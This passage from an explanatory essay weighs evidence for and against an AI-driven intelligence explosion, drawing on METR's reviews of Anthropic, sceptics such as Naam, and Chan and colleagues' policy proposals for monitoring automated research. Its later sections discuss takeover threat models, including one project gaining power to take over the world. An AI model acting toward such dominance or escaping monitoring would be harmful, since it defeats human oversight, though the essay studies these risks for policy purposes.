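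Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that an explosion is possible and that a plausible route to one fits the available evidence. They think the gains from automation were not yet large enough to start one but were probably getting close. They are uncertain about nearly everything that would decide the matter, from the returns to research effort to the length of training runs, and they give no probability. Their case for acting now rests on how large the harm could be and how little time there would be to respond, so a reader who thinks an explosion is unlikely could still accept it.

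According to Lorica, METR later reported that it had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz points out, however, that Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version of the report. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

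### The sceptics' case

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote the most detailed recent argument against an imminent intelligence explosion. Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself, and he expects it to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

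Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's main reasons:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.
- Because of diminishing returns, each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress therefore requires exponentially more computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating.

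The last point was easier to defend in September than it is now. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. METR's estimate includes internal models, which Naam could not have used. The reply relies on data that outsiders cannot see and on a measure of ability that Anthropic designed.

Revenue can mislead in a similar way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Combined growth would have sped up even if each company had kept its earlier pace, because OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. For example, if one company earns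 $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 million and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

Naam's figure of 5 to 10 is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, and another of their estimates already puts it above the threshold. Even if Naam is right about today's gap, its importance depends on how quickly the loop is strengthening. A gap of that size would close in 14 to 20 months if the loop's strength doubled every six months, and in roughly five to seven years if it doubled every two years. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needs better data.

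The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. As Smith explains, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further gain has required more research spending, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion without ruling it out.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and wasted effort. It predicts that AI will become central to developing new models, but that progress will remain closer to linear than exponential.

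The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks the sceptics underestimate how well AI research suits AI. In his view, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years because it could practise on mathematics whose answers a computer can check. AI research offers similar practice, because developers can measure, for instance, how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel expects AI that excels at such research to produce as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

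One critic replied that choosing a measure that AI cannot exploit is most of the work, and that someone still has to supply suitable training data. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers the point about data by citing a study that Patel commissioned on training methods from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the improvement than better network designs did, but most of the gains from data came from new ways to filter text or generate it artificially, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in any other subject.

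That answer is persuasive about who does the work, but the comparison with mathematics has another weakness. An AI can test a proof by checking its logic, but it may have to run a large experiment to test a training method. AIs may therefore need far less computing power per discovery in mathematics than in AI research.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can say which operations a machine would have to perform to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would rule out predicting any new technology, since nobody can fully describe an invention before someone has invented it. Häggström is right that our not knowing the method does not show that AI will fail to find one. Hattiangadi's objection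 still has some force against confident predictions of a date, because forecasts based on trends don't explain the missing steps.

The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed had a more specific worry about whether AI can pick out the best research ideas. One doctoral student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that even experienced scientists struggle to tell which are which, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical. A researcher with experience at the companies answered that people there had seen similar objections proved wrong before. Anthropic's comparisons of Claude with its own staff partly support both views. Its models often improved on a researcher's poor choice of next step, but seldom on a strong one.

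### Interests and selection effects

The people with the best evidence work for companies that benefit from optimism about AI. Investors fund those companies because they expect AI to become far more capable, and many employees stand to gain if the investors are right. Several interviewees said that the companies had an incentive to exaggerate, and that "deep believers" tended to leave universities to join them. Clark says he both narrates AI progress and helps to cause it.

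Academics face the opposite pressures. One professor said that scepticism is part of the culture, and that people who do not criticise seem not to know enough. A company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they discussed human-level AI. Academics also have less access to the newest systems, so some of their doubts may be based on models that the companies have already replaced.

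Chan and colleagues' paper combines both groups, but its 22 authors are not a representative sample. They chose to sign a call for action, and four of them list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Two others, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, helped write some of the research that the case for an explosion depends on. Their agreement shows that credible researchers with different employers take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show what most researchers think.

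Independent evaluators can correct for some of this. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR later found a twofold speed-up, which is more credible because its team had expected a smaller one. However, METR reports that Anthropic withheld evidence to avoid helping its competitors. This is understandable, but it makes the conclusions harder to challenge.

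### Will one actor end up dominant?

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion often leave open whether a single company or country will be in charge. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the outlook common among people who work on AI safety as three claims: AI will soon improve itself, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will transform the world soon afterwards. None of these claims is about who will be in charge.

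In the interviews, six of the 25 researchers raised concentration of power as a risk. One thought that the first group to automate AI research could gain permanent control over the future of AI. Field and colleagues asked an open question about risks, so the count of six is hard to interpret. The other 19 may have considered dominance unlikely, or may have been thinking about something else.

Seventeen of the researchers expected companies or governments to reserve more and more of their best research systems for internal use. Such secrecy would make a lead easier to keep. In the study's stricter count, which includes only the 20 who gave a clear answer about the AI companies, ten expected the companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

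The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned that a company could use its limited chips for its own research instead of serving customers. But ten pointed out that companies need revenue and investors. A start-up founder said the companies had to raise another $20 billion every year, so holding back a model was expensive. Three doubted that secrecy would work, because staff change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries. Seven expected governments to step in, and one company researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid them".

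These answers are stronger evidence that the leader will try to protect its advantage than that it will succeed. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others. They also say that diffusion could preserve those checks, but they don't estimate which effect would be stronger. In 2019, Kokotajlo put the chance of one project becoming able to take over the world at 30 percent or more. His is one of the few published estimates, and he later withdrew part of the argument behind it.

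### What Chan and colleagues ask of governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to first find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report standard measurements to governments and independent auditors, including how much of their research AI performs, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a new model internally, or station auditors inside the company, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

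They also ask governments to prepare ways to slow or redirect an explosion. A rule might limit how much AI's abilities could increase in a given period, or let a company continue only if it could properly monitor its automated research. Countries would develop ways to check one another's compliance, share incident reports and make clear how they would respond if a rival began scaling up automated research.

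Finally, they want institutions to adapt in advance, since ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had started. Governments would write and rehearse emergency plans. To stop one office from outmatching the rest, they could give other branches of government and citizens' groups timely access to capable AI.

The researchers in the interviews also favoured transparency. They were split on "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One explained that defining such a limit more precisely makes it match the danger less closely, because a company can stay below a particular test score while its research accelerates. Reporting avoids that problem, but it gives governments detailed knowledge of the leading companies' work, and stronger rules would give them power over it. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could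 use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favoured.
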